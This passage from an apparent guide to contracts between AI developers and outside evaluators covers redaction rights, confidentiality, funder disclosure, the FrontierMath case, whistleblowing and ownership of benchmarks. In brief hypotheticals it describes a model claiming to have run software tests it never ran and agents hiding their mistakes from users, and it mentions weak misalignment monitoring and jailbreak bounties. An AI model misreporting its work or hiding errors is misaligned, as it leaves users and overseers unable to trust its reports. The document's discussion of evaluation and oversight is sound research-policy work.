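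| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment in its pilot; computing costs, devices and workspace | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Apollo Research and Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |

The Next Web, which published Stan's article, reported that Anthropic was paying Faculty and had admitted in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. METR is stricter, refusing money from leading AI companies and donations from their employees, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied the team's equipment and workspace.

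An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the developer for its next invitation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, raises this objection to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

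Bak-Coleman argues that the standard cannot address how the prospect of future access influences a current evaluation. The standard's checklist also covers only staff who work for the developer during the evaluation, so it misses recent jobs and pending offers, whereas medical journals commonly ask about the previous few years. One person on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".

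This doesn't show that anyone softened a report. It does mean that a good publication clause removes only one source of pressure.

### Redaction in practice

The clearest example of a redaction right in use is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

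Anthropic had the same redaction right as in METR's review of its risk report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

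Readers of that assessment know what METR concluded, how unsure it was and roughly how much evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the estimate. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because the amount of important material redacted varies so much between reports. In its risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026, METR made nearly the opposite statement, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. Without the two statements, readers might have thought the reports were equally well supported.

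Sometimes an evaluator can also disclose whether the withheld evidence is favorable to the developer. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it did not intend, was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version had led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

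Careful wording can also leave readers less informed, even when nothing is visibly redacted. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

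"Less than two" was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a check for factual errors would not have caught it. An evaluator needs the right to comment on emphasis as well as accuracy.

Developers can also leave evidence out of a report before the redaction stage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on non-public evidence. METR did not review the decisions to leave that evidence out. In a 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report and commented on the redactions. This is a better check, but it still covers only material included in the full draft.

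### The case for review, and the objection to it

Developers defend review mainly as a way to protect security, keep trade secrets and correct factual errors. Critics reply that a developer being assessed should not control the text of the assessment. That is a strong objection to an approval right, but the three reasons for review need to be considered separately.

Factual errors are the easiest problem to address, and a right to comment is enough. Developers know their own systems, and outsiders sometimes make mistakes about them, as in Anthropic's usage-data pilot. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving the developer a limited time to identify errors while the evaluator keeps editorial control. If the two sides still disagree, the evaluator can print the developer's objection beside the finding.

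Security concerns can justify withholding more. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, other evaluators can repeat it. But it allows what the UK AI Security Institute summarises as "selective disclosure". An evaluator may withhold details about weapons, datasets for testing cyberattacks or ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing such material could enable misuse, and test questions that leak into training data make the test unreliable.

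The dangerous details are usually a small part of a paper. A laboratory can report how often an attack worked without publishing the attack itself. If the danger comes from a flaw that the developer can fix, a fixed delay should be enough. Google's security team Project Zero normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, so an AI developer is unlikely to need an unlimited period.

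Trade secrets are difficult to handle because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. In METR's autumn assessment, for example, evidence of how Anthropic speeds up its research could also help a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts may be sincere, and someone worried about the pace of AI development might even welcome them, since publishing the material could speed up other developers.

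A narrower definition of "confidential", the subject of the next section, helps only a little here, because the evidence really is secret. But the contract can settle who decides what to cut and how much the evaluator can say about the cuts. At present the developer usually decides. It has an interest in protecting its reputation as well as its secrets, and outsiders can't tell which a particular cut protects.

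In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is enough to trust an evaluator who has seen everything. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Financial auditors can give a short verdict because their profession has settled standards for reaching one, but research on whether people could lose control of AI has no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra therefore argues that this field can't build safety standards on opaque judgement. Other researchers need the evidence to find out which methods work.

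*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that demands for detailed disclosure may make developers less willing to take part, since participation is voluntary. METR's experience suggests that a redaction right need not prevent criticism. METR publicly called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and, in a separate published review, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

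On this evidence, a narrow redaction right seems acceptable in exchange for access that outsiders could not otherwise get, as long as the evaluator can disclose that material was cut, how important it was and which way it points. The case for requiring the developer's approval is much weaker. Anthropic signs off new evaluators' reports on the grounds that these evaluators are still learning how its models work. Inexperienced evaluators may well make more mistakes and accidentally reveal more secrets, but a developer can deal with both by commenting on drafts and redacting the secrets.

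## Confidentiality and disclosure of the funder

The contract's definition of confidential information usually determines what the funder can redact from a manuscript. It also limits what a researcher may say in talks, interviews and emails to colleagues, which do not go through manuscript review.

### The parts of a confidentiality clause

An older, undated version of OpenAI's Business Terms has a fairly standard confidentiality clause, with the same parts as most non-disclosure agreements. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to the agreement, captured a newer version in August 2026, so a researcher should check the current text.

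| Part | OpenAI's older terms | What a researcher could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Information that one party identifies as confidential, or that the other should reasonably understand to be confidential | Only information marked in writing, with spoken information confirmed in writing within 30 days |
| Exceptions | Information that is public, already known, rightfully received from someone else, or independently developed | The same, plus the project's results |
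| Who may see it | Employees, contractors and agents who need it and have their own duty of secrecy | Co-authors and students as well |
| Duration | Continues after the agreement ends, with no end date | A fixed term, with an exception for trade secrets |
| Return or destruction | OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days of termination; the clause sets no such duty for the customer | A right to keep an archive copy |
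| Disclosure required by law | Allowed, with reasonable efforts to warn the other party first | Voluntary reports to public authorities as well |

Under this definition, OpenAI doesn't have to mark information as confidential. If one of its engineers mentions on a call that a separate filter, not the model, produces most refusals, the researcher has to guess whether that is a secret. If the researcher's own experiments later show the same thing, the exception for independent development should apply, but the researcher may have to prove that the finding was independent, and dated laboratory notes would help.

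Under the contract, only employees, contractors and agents of the researcher's own institution may see the information, so sharing it with a co-author at another university could also be a breach.

Even a carefully drafted contract can leave it unclear how long confidentiality lasts. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement doesn't list confidentiality among the provisions that survive termination. But termination doesn't affect obligations that have already "accrued", which may include the duty to protect information shared before then. A researcher would be unwise to assume that the duty ends with the contract.

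Many non-disclosure agreements require the recipient to return or destroy everything when the agreement ends. Universities and journals often expect researchers to keep their data for years, and a laboratory that has destroyed its logs of a model's answers can't defend its paper against a challenge. A clause letting the institution keep one secure copy "to verify and defend the Results" should satisfy both sides.

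### When the finding itself is confidential

A definition can block publication even if the agreement has no publication clause. Consider this invented wording:

> Confidential Information includes all Results and all information about the behaviour of the Funder's models.

Suppose a laboratory tests an unreleased model and finds that, in 8% of coding tasks, the model claims to have run software tests that it never ran. This finding is information about the model's behaviour, so it is confidential. The usual exceptions don't help much. The behaviour isn't public, the laboratory didn't know about it beforehand, and nobody else told the laboratory about it. The laboratory discovered the behaviour itself, but because it used the developer's secret model, the developer can dispute that the discovery was independent.

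OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* invites vetted testers to look for a single prompt that defeats the model's biological safeguards, under a non-disclosure agreement that covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The secrecy is easy to justify for a working prompt but harder for every finding, since that could include how long OpenAI took to fix a flaw. This is paid testing, and applicants know about the secrecy in advance, but a research group should resist the same wording in a grant.

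OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, which concerns customers' personal data, similarly allows a customer to audit OpenAI's compliance at the customer's expense but makes the results OpenAI's confidential information.

Ambiguous wording can also put a finding at risk. The older Business Terms say that confidential information includes "Customer Content", which covers both the customer's prompts and the model's answers. The sentence probably protects the customer, who owns the answers, from disclosure by OpenAI. It doesn't say so, however, and a research agreement should:

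> "Confidential Information" means non-public information that the Funder gives the Institution in writing and marks "confidential". It does not include Results, outputs of the Funder's models, or observations of how those models behave.

A developer may reasonably object that this would let a laboratory reveal an unreleased model. The contract can separately require the laboratory to keep the model's existence secret for six months or until its release, whichever comes first.

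### Clauses that hide the funder

An agreement can require the parties to keep its existence, the funder's name or the terms of the support secret. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement has a "No Publicity" clause that bars each party from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission each time. In an ordinary sale, this stops either company from using the other in its advertising. But a line in a paper thanking OpenAI for credits is also a public statement about the relationship. OpenAI might well give permission, and may never have enforced the clause against a researcher, but a careful researcher would get permission in writing.

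OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) allow a winner to use OpenAI's name to state that it won the award, but require written approval for other uses. Read literally, this would require a winner to get approval before naming OpenAI in a study of its models, although the drafters were probably thinking of endorsements and logos. OpenAI may use the winner's name and a description of the project in its promotional materials.

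Keeping a funder secret conflicts with disclosure rules that researchers can't waive. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires accepted papers to list funding and competing interests. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose support for the work and the sponsor's role in it. American researchers who apply for federal grants must list their other sources of support. Stanford's openness policy also bars research contracts that stop the university from disclosing the contract's existence or the funder's identity, with narrow exceptions such as some anonymous gifts.

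A promise to keep a funder's name secret doesn't excuse a false statement to a journal. If the journal requires researchers to disclose their funding, a researcher who made that promise would need the funder's permission to name it before they could honestly submit the paper. A secrecy clause can therefore have the same effect as a right to approve submission, even if the funder only wanted to keep its name out of the news.

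Naming the funder is often not enough. Readers also need to know whether it could review the paper, owned the data or had early access to the results. This wording covers both:

> The Institution and its researchers may at any time disclose the Funder's name, the form and amount of its support, and its rights over the data, the Results and their publication.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems used to test AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 scored below 2% on it, and that OpenAI's o3 then scored slightly over 25%. OpenAI announced o3's result on December 20, the same day the public learned that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

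According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owned. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

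Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission about six weeks later, shortly before the o3 launch. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, which Epoch posted about seven hours before the launch event, thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but didn't disclose what OpenAI owned or could see. Epoch disclosed this only in January 2025, after a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

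More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that their own non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems. Epoch told them not to email about the problems or put them in online editing tools, and the post's author believed most contributors expected the questions to stay private. Some commenters on the post thought contributors would have refused the work if they had known who was paying.

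Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later said it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI or disclosing its access, but not from saying that an AI company was the sponsor. In that case, Epoch was responsible for the secrecy that the contract didn't require. Besiroglu accepted this and wrote that Epoch should have made transparency with contributors a non-negotiable condition.

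The accounts conflict on what Epoch told contributors who asked. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI laboratory without naming the laboratory. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch had disclosed its relationship with OpenAI to those who explicitly asked.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. An OpenAI employee, Nat McAleese, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Several readers urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. One contributor doubted that a written agreement would be very reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had complied.

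Banning only training would also leave a gap, because a company could still test many experimental models on a set of problems and keep whatever changes raise the score. A written term should therefore cover "training, model selection and any other use in development".

Keeping solutions secret is a better protection because it doesn't depend on trust. But the set of problems with secret solutions was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that the set existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

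Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the later split. OpenAI had all 290 private questions in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also funded, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. Epoch compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on each part:

| Set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the held-out part |
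|---|---|---|
| Main set | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If access had given the model a large advantage, it should have done much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. On Tier 4 it did worse on those problems, and the difference was not statistically significant in either set. But the held-out parts contain only 53 and 20 problems, so the comparison could miss a small advantage. It also can't show whether having the main set's questions helped OpenAI, since OpenAI had all of them.

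The contract did not stop Epoch from publishing a score of 11% for o3-mini, against OpenAI's own figure of 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses this gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers some innocent explanations for such differences: OpenAI may have used better tools or more computing, or tested on different problems. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed a finding. The confidentiality still did harm, because mathematicians couldn't make an informed choice about the work, and for a time readers couldn't judge how independent the benchmark was.

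Epoch has since changed its practice. In June 2025 it committed to owning its future benchmarks, giving AI companies equal access to them, telling all contributors who is paying, and naming the funders at release. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and that it published all results regardless of performance.

A newer benchmark follows most of these commitments. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a pilot set of unsolved problems, names Schmidt Sciences as the funder. Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions, and promises that this access will be uniform and non-exclusive. A buyer that solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns this benchmark, and that OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark fully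 launched in July 2026.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists its paid work, including two OpenAI projects in 2026, though it may omit engagements under $30,000. Disclosure couldn't undo the original contract, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the page for the version released in June 2026, still states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Non-disparagement and publicity

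A non-disparagement clause forbids one party from criticising the other, often even when the criticism is true. The best-known example in AI concerned employees. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements.

There seems to be no documented non-disparagement clause in an AI developer's research award. OpenAI's cybersecurity grant terms have none, and neither do its additional terms for safety researchers with early access to its models. This is only modest reassurance, because most signed awards are private and such a clause might itself be secret.

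A publicity clause can have some of the same effect. Suppose a researcher wants to write, "The company cut off our access a week after we sent it our paper." Under a clause like the one in OpenAI's services agreement, that is a public statement about the relationship and needs the company's permission. The researcher could still criticise the model but not describe how the company had responded to the criticism. A narrower clause would protect both parties from false endorsements:

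> Neither party shall use the other's name or logo to suggest an endorsement. Nothing in this Agreement restricts truthful statements about the Funder, its products or its dealings with the Institution.

The second sentence needs an exception for properly defined confidential information, or the developer's lawyers will strike it out.

### Reporting a serious hazard

A researcher who finds a serious hazard should normally tell the developer first, since usually only the developer can fix it. OpenAI runs a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program for such reports. A confidentiality clause that covers the finding becomes a problem when the developer disagrees or does nothing.

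The standard exception for disclosures "required by law" lets a researcher answer a subpoena, but not warn a regulator or the public when no law requires it.

Whistleblower laws fill only part of this gap. In the United States, most protect employees from their employer, and a professor with a developer's grant is not the developer's employee. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects developers' employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not outside grantees. The law also provides for a state channel through which anyone, including a grantee, can report such an incident, though the channel doesn't cancel a confidentiality clause.

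Two federal rules are broader. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects any individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act gives immunity under trade-secret law, but this may not prevent a claim for breach of contract. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting to the agency a possible securities violation, such as a company misleading investors about safety. Neither rule covers reports about a dangerous model whose developer has broken no law.

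Outside grantees have better protection in the European Union. Its whistleblower directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed people and those working for contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. A grantee with a research contract would probably qualify, though this may depend on the country and the form of the award. Under the directive, a contract cannot waive these protections. Like the American rules, the directive applies to breaches of law, so a report about a lawful hazard may not qualify.

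A developer can also retaliate against a grantee without dismissing anyone, simply by not renewing the credits. The contract therefore has to provide some of the protection that the law does not:

> Nothing in this Agreement prevents a researcher from reporting a suspected hazard or violation of law to a public authority, or from getting legal advice. If the Funder has not addressed a serious hazard within 30 days of a report, the Institution may warn the public, leaving out details that would enable misuse. The Funder shall not reduce or end its support because of such a report or warning.

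Some flaws take longer than 30 days to fix, so a developer might ask for 90. That would be reasonable if the researcher could still alert a public authority immediately.

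## Ownership and licensing of results

A researcher who is free to publish a paper may still be unable to release the code and data behind it. The owner of the code and data decides who else may use them, usually by granting a licence (permission to use something on stated terms).

Research contracts divide intellectual property into background and foreground. Background is what each party owned before the project or created outside it, such as a university's testing software or a developer's unreleased model. Foreground is what the project produces.

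Owning the foreground may be of little use without access to the background. If a benchmark runs only inside a developer's own testing software, a university that owns every question would still need the developer's permission to let anyone run it. UIDP's *Contract Accord 5* (2020), guidance from an association of universities and companies, explains that companies funding research have a similar worry and want assurance that no undeclared university patent will block them from using what they paid for. It advises universities to limit any promise about background to a named researcher's inventions or a single laboratory. A broader promise could affect professors who have never heard of the project.

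### The usual allocations

| Owner of the results | Publishing | Reusing them in later research | Sharing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institution, with a licence to the funder | Free, unless another clause limits it | Free | Free, unless the funder has exclusive rights or an option on them |
| Both jointly | Free, unless another clause limits it | Generally free | In the US, either can usually grant non-exclusive licences |
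| The funder | Depends on the rights the contract gives back | Depends on the same rights | Needs the funder's permission |
| Nobody, because the owner has dedicated the results to the public | Free | Free | Free for everyone, including competitors |

In American sponsored research, the party whose employees made an invention generally owns it, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 6* (2020). When a university owns the invention, the funder usually gets at least a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence for its own research and development, and the university can license the same invention to others. If the funder negotiates an exclusive licence, the university still keeps the right to use the invention in research and teaching. If the agreement doesn't cover inventions, the funder gets no rights to those the university makes alone.

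Joint ownership can complicate licensing. UIDP's *Contract Accord 16* (2020) describes joint owners of software as free to license it non-exclusively without sharing the income. But US copyright law by default requires a co-owner to share licensing profits, so the contract should specify whether they are shared. In England, a co-owner generally can't license the work without the other's consent.

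When the funder owns the results, researchers' freedom depends on the rights the contract gives them. These rights vary widely within the Lambert toolkit, a set of model contracts for British universities and companies. The Lambert Working Group's *University and business collaboration agreements* (2016) includes a contract-research model under which the company owns the results and the university can't publish without the company's permission. In another model, for health emergencies, the company also owns the results, but the university may publish them, including "poor" or "negative" ones, and they do not count as confidential information. A developer could therefore own a benchmark without controlling what researchers publish about it, but only if the contract protects publication separately.

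### What AI research produces

A standard foreground clause may not cover most of what an AI laboratory makes. UIDP's guidance defines foreground intellectual property as potentially patentable inventions and treats software, copyright and other results separately. If a contract gives the university only its "Inventions", it could be unclear who owns a new dataset. The table shows what usually protects each kind of result in the United States and what the contract should settle.

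| Result | Main protection | What to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Copyright, occasionally a patent | When the team may release it, and under which licence |
| Dataset | Copyright in original text and in the selection of material, but not in facts | Whether the team may release the whole dataset or only statistics |
| Benchmark | Copyright in the questions and code; secrecy for held-out answers | Who may run it, correct it and publish scores |
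| Model weights | Secrecy and contract; copyright is uncertain | Whether the licence for the original model allows the release of a modified one |
| Jailbreak prompts, which defeat a model's safeguards | Secrecy; perhaps copyright in longer ones | Whether the team may keep them for retesting and share them with other evaluators |
| Evaluation method | Secrecy, or a patent if it qualifies; copyright covers only the written description | Whether the team may use it on other developers' models |
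| Patentable invention | Patent | Who files, who pays and who gets a licence |

The rows on prompts and methods are easy to neglect because neither has much commercial value. But if a developer owns the prompts that made its model fail, it could stop the laboratory from using them to check whether a later version is safer. If it owns the method, the laboratory may not be able to compare that model with a rival's.

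### Who owns model outputs

Developers' current terms mostly leave ownership of model outputs with the customer, though Amazon's Nova AI Challenge took the opposite approach. The ownership clause mentioned earlier remained in OpenAI's *Services Agreement* when ConductAtlas captured the terms in August 2026. Google "won't claim ownership" of generated content under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

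Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also make the customer the owner, but Anthropic's assignment of its own rights is "subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". A researcher who broke the usage policy while testing a safeguard might therefore not receive those rights. Anthropic would have some difficulty using this condition against a researcher, because the same section disclaims any rights Anthropic receives in customers' content. A grant agreement could remove the doubt by making the assignment unconditional.

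Ownership under these terms may give a laboratory little legal protection. According to Terms.Law (2024, since updated), a legal-information site, purely AI-generated work gets no copyright in the United States after *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 appeals court decision that the Supreme Court declined to review. A laboratory that publishes 50,000 unedited model answers probably can't use copyright to stop others from copying them, although its own labels and commentary may qualify. The same problem affects code that an AI agent wrote with little human contribution. Generated code may also be subject to other people's licences, according to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), so a team should check it before release.

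A researcher can own an output and still be barred from using it to build a competing model. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally forbid customers from disclosing a preview product's outputs to a third party without Google's written permission, which would rule out printing them in a paper. The ban has many exceptions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google's agent platform, so a researcher has to check whether it covers the particular model and service.

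Researchers can also give a developer rights in their own material. Google uses prompts and responses from its unpaid services to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, and human reviewers may read them. A team that ran a secret benchmark on the free tier could therefore expose the questions to the developer it was testing. Google does not use prompts or responses from its paid services to improve its products, and it applies the same data terms to free use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's agreement bars the company from using customers' content for development unless they agree, and Anthropic's terms bar the company from training models on customers' content.

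Feedback is an exception, because both OpenAI and Anthropic may freely use what customers send them. If a researcher reports a jailbreak and suggests a fix, the developer can probably adopt the fix without paying, but the feedback clause does not stop the researcher from publishing it.

### Options, patent promises and open release

An option gives the funder a limited time to obtain further rights, often an exclusive licence. Universities usually prefer to negotiate the price once an invention exists. UIDP warns that agreeing a royalty beforehand can have tax consequences for the university. Some universities offer fixed prices. Under UCF's *Industry-Sponsored Innovation Partnership Program* (2026), a company can choose an option on a non-exclusive commercial licence for 5% of the research contract's value, with no further royalties.

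An option can delay the release of code even when the laboratory is free to publish its paper. Suppose a developer has twelve months to decide whether it wants an exclusive licence to a laboratory's testing software. The laboratory can't release the software as open source during that time without undermining the option, so readers would have the finding but not the software needed to reproduce it. The simplest remedy is to exclude code, datasets and benchmarks from the option. UIDP recommends stating any plan for open-source release in the project's statement of work.

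A promise not to assert patents solves a different problem. The university may release its code freely while the funder holds a patent on a technique that the code uses. Some open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, include patent permission from those who contribute code, but a funder that only provided money would not be a contributor. The contract could add:

> The Funder shall not assert any patent against anyone for using the released code or benchmark in research or to evaluate AI models. This promise binds any later owner of the patent.

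Some funders require open release, as Google does for academic awards that are not gifts. The University of Maryland lets researchers apply a blanket waiver of its intellectual property policy when a sponsor requires this. The university's consent may not be enough, because UIDP notes that everyone who wrote the software, including students and visitors, must approve an open-source licence. A team should therefore get their agreement before the project starts. An open-release clause also needs an exception for dangerous material. Otherwise, it could oblige a laboratory to publish working jailbreaks before the developer has fixed the flaws they exploit.

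### Students and federal money

Students do not always fall under the policies that make university employees assign their inventions to the university, especially if the university does not pay them. Companies therefore expect everyone on a sponsored project to sign an assignment. A student can reasonably agree to this, but a thesis needs separate protection, because a degree may depend on work that the funder owns. This wording would help:

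> Each student may include the Results in a thesis, submit and defend it, and deposit it in the university's public library. The student owns the copyright in the thesis.

Researchers should also be careful with forms they sign while visiting a developer. In *Stanford v. Roche*, a researcher had agreed to assign future inventions to Stanford, but then signed a company's visitor form that immediately assigned them to the company. The company's form took precedence, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Bayh-Dole Act did not change that result, even though the research had received federal money.

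The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities keep inventions they make with US federal money, subject to conditions. The regulations under the act, eCFR's *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms* (1987), cover any invention "conceived or first actually reduced to practice" during federally funded work. Reducing an invention to practice roughly means making it work. If a student on a federal grant thinks of a way to detect when a model is concealing its reasoning, then gets it working with a developer's money, the act still applies because the student conceived the invention on the federal project.

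The developer's project is outside the rules only if it goes beyond the planned and committed activities of the federal project and does not diminish or distract from them. Keeping the federal and developer money in separate accounts is not enough. The university should therefore write a separate statement of work for each project before it accepts the developer's money.

If the act applies, the university must report the invention, and the government gets a free, irrevocable licence to use it. A university generally needs the federal agency's approval to assign the invention to a company, so it may be unable to honour a clause giving the developer ownership of everything. In some circumstances, the government can also "march in" and license the invention to others. Mondaq's *Navigating Bayh-Dole Compliance in 2025* describes a Commerce Department letter that purported to begin this process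 against Harvard, partly over alleged delays in disclosing inventions.

The act covers inventions, so it does not determine who owns most benchmarks or datasets. But federal awards usually also give the government rights in software and other copyrighted work, and UIDP notes that those rights take precedence over anything the university promises a company. The law may also change. *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) opposes recent suggestions that the government should manage the research it funds as a venture fund would.

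### When a rival asks to use a benchmark

Copyright gives a benchmark's owner considerable control over running and correcting it, because running it normally involves copying the questions and correcting it involves making a new version. Nobody can own a score, since it is a fact, but the owner can require users to agree not to publish scores before supplying the questions. The owner can also keep the answers secret so that nobody else can calculate a score. Epoch, for example, could publish FrontierMath scores but needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems.

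Suppose a developer called Alder gives a university team $300,000 to build a benchmark of 1,000 tasks that test whether AI agents hide their mistakes from users. The team keeps 200 of the tasks secret. Alder's best model hides its mistakes in 9% of tasks. A rival developer, Birch, then asks to test its own unreleased model, and the team discovers that 30 tasks have faulty answer keys.

If the university owns the benchmark and Alder has a non-exclusive licence, the team can let Birch use it on whatever terms the university chooses. The team can also correct the 30 tasks, rerun both models and publish the new scores. Alder could still cause difficulty if it has an unexpired exclusive option, or if the tasks rely on grading software that Alder owns. The team should have obtained permission at the start to test any company's models with that software.

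Under joint ownership in the United States, the university can normally license the tasks to Birch without asking Alder, though it may owe Alder a share of any fee. Alder has the same freedom, so it could give the secret tasks to another company, or correct the benchmark differently and publish a competing version. Readers might then see two scores for the same model under the same benchmark name. The parties need to agree on secrecy and on who maintains the official version.

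If Alder owns the benchmark, Birch has to ask Alder for permission to use it, and Alder can refuse or charge a fee. The team's options depend on the rights it received back. A right to use the tasks for "academic and research purposes" probably lets the team test Birch's public models for a paper, but it less clearly covers a private test that Birch pays for. The team may also need Alder's permission to release the corrected tasks. Unless the contract also gave Alder the method, the team could write a new benchmark using the same general idea, since copyright does not protect ideas. That would take time and money, and the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

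Alder has legitimate interests here. It wants to keep using what it paid for, and it may fear that Birch will train on the questions. A permanent licence meets the first concern. For the second, the team can run Birch's model itself and keep the secret tasks on its own computers, with a promise from Birch not to retain or train on them. Alder doesn't need to own the benchmark for either purpose, so the team could propose:

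> The Institution owns the Benchmark and grants the Funder a permanent, non-exclusive licence to use it. The Institution may correct the Benchmark, let anyone run it, including the Funder's competitors, and publish scores for any model. It shall give all developers the same access to the held-out tasks.

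## Limits on using models and data

Funded researchers usually have to follow the same terms of service and usage policy as other customers. These forbid several things researchers may need to do to test a model's safety, such as prompting it to misbehave. Researchers can therefore lack permission to run an experiment even if they are free to publish anything.

### What current terms forbid

Each developer spreads its restrictions over several documents with different dates. OpenAI's services agreement for business and API customers dates from May 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) dates OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe to March 5, 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* took effect on June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, and Anthropic revised its usage policy that September. The table compares these documents with Google's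 2026 terms for its Gemini API, Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4, a model whose weights the public can download.

| Developer | Training other models | Reverse engineering and extraction | Bypassing safeguards | Possible exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
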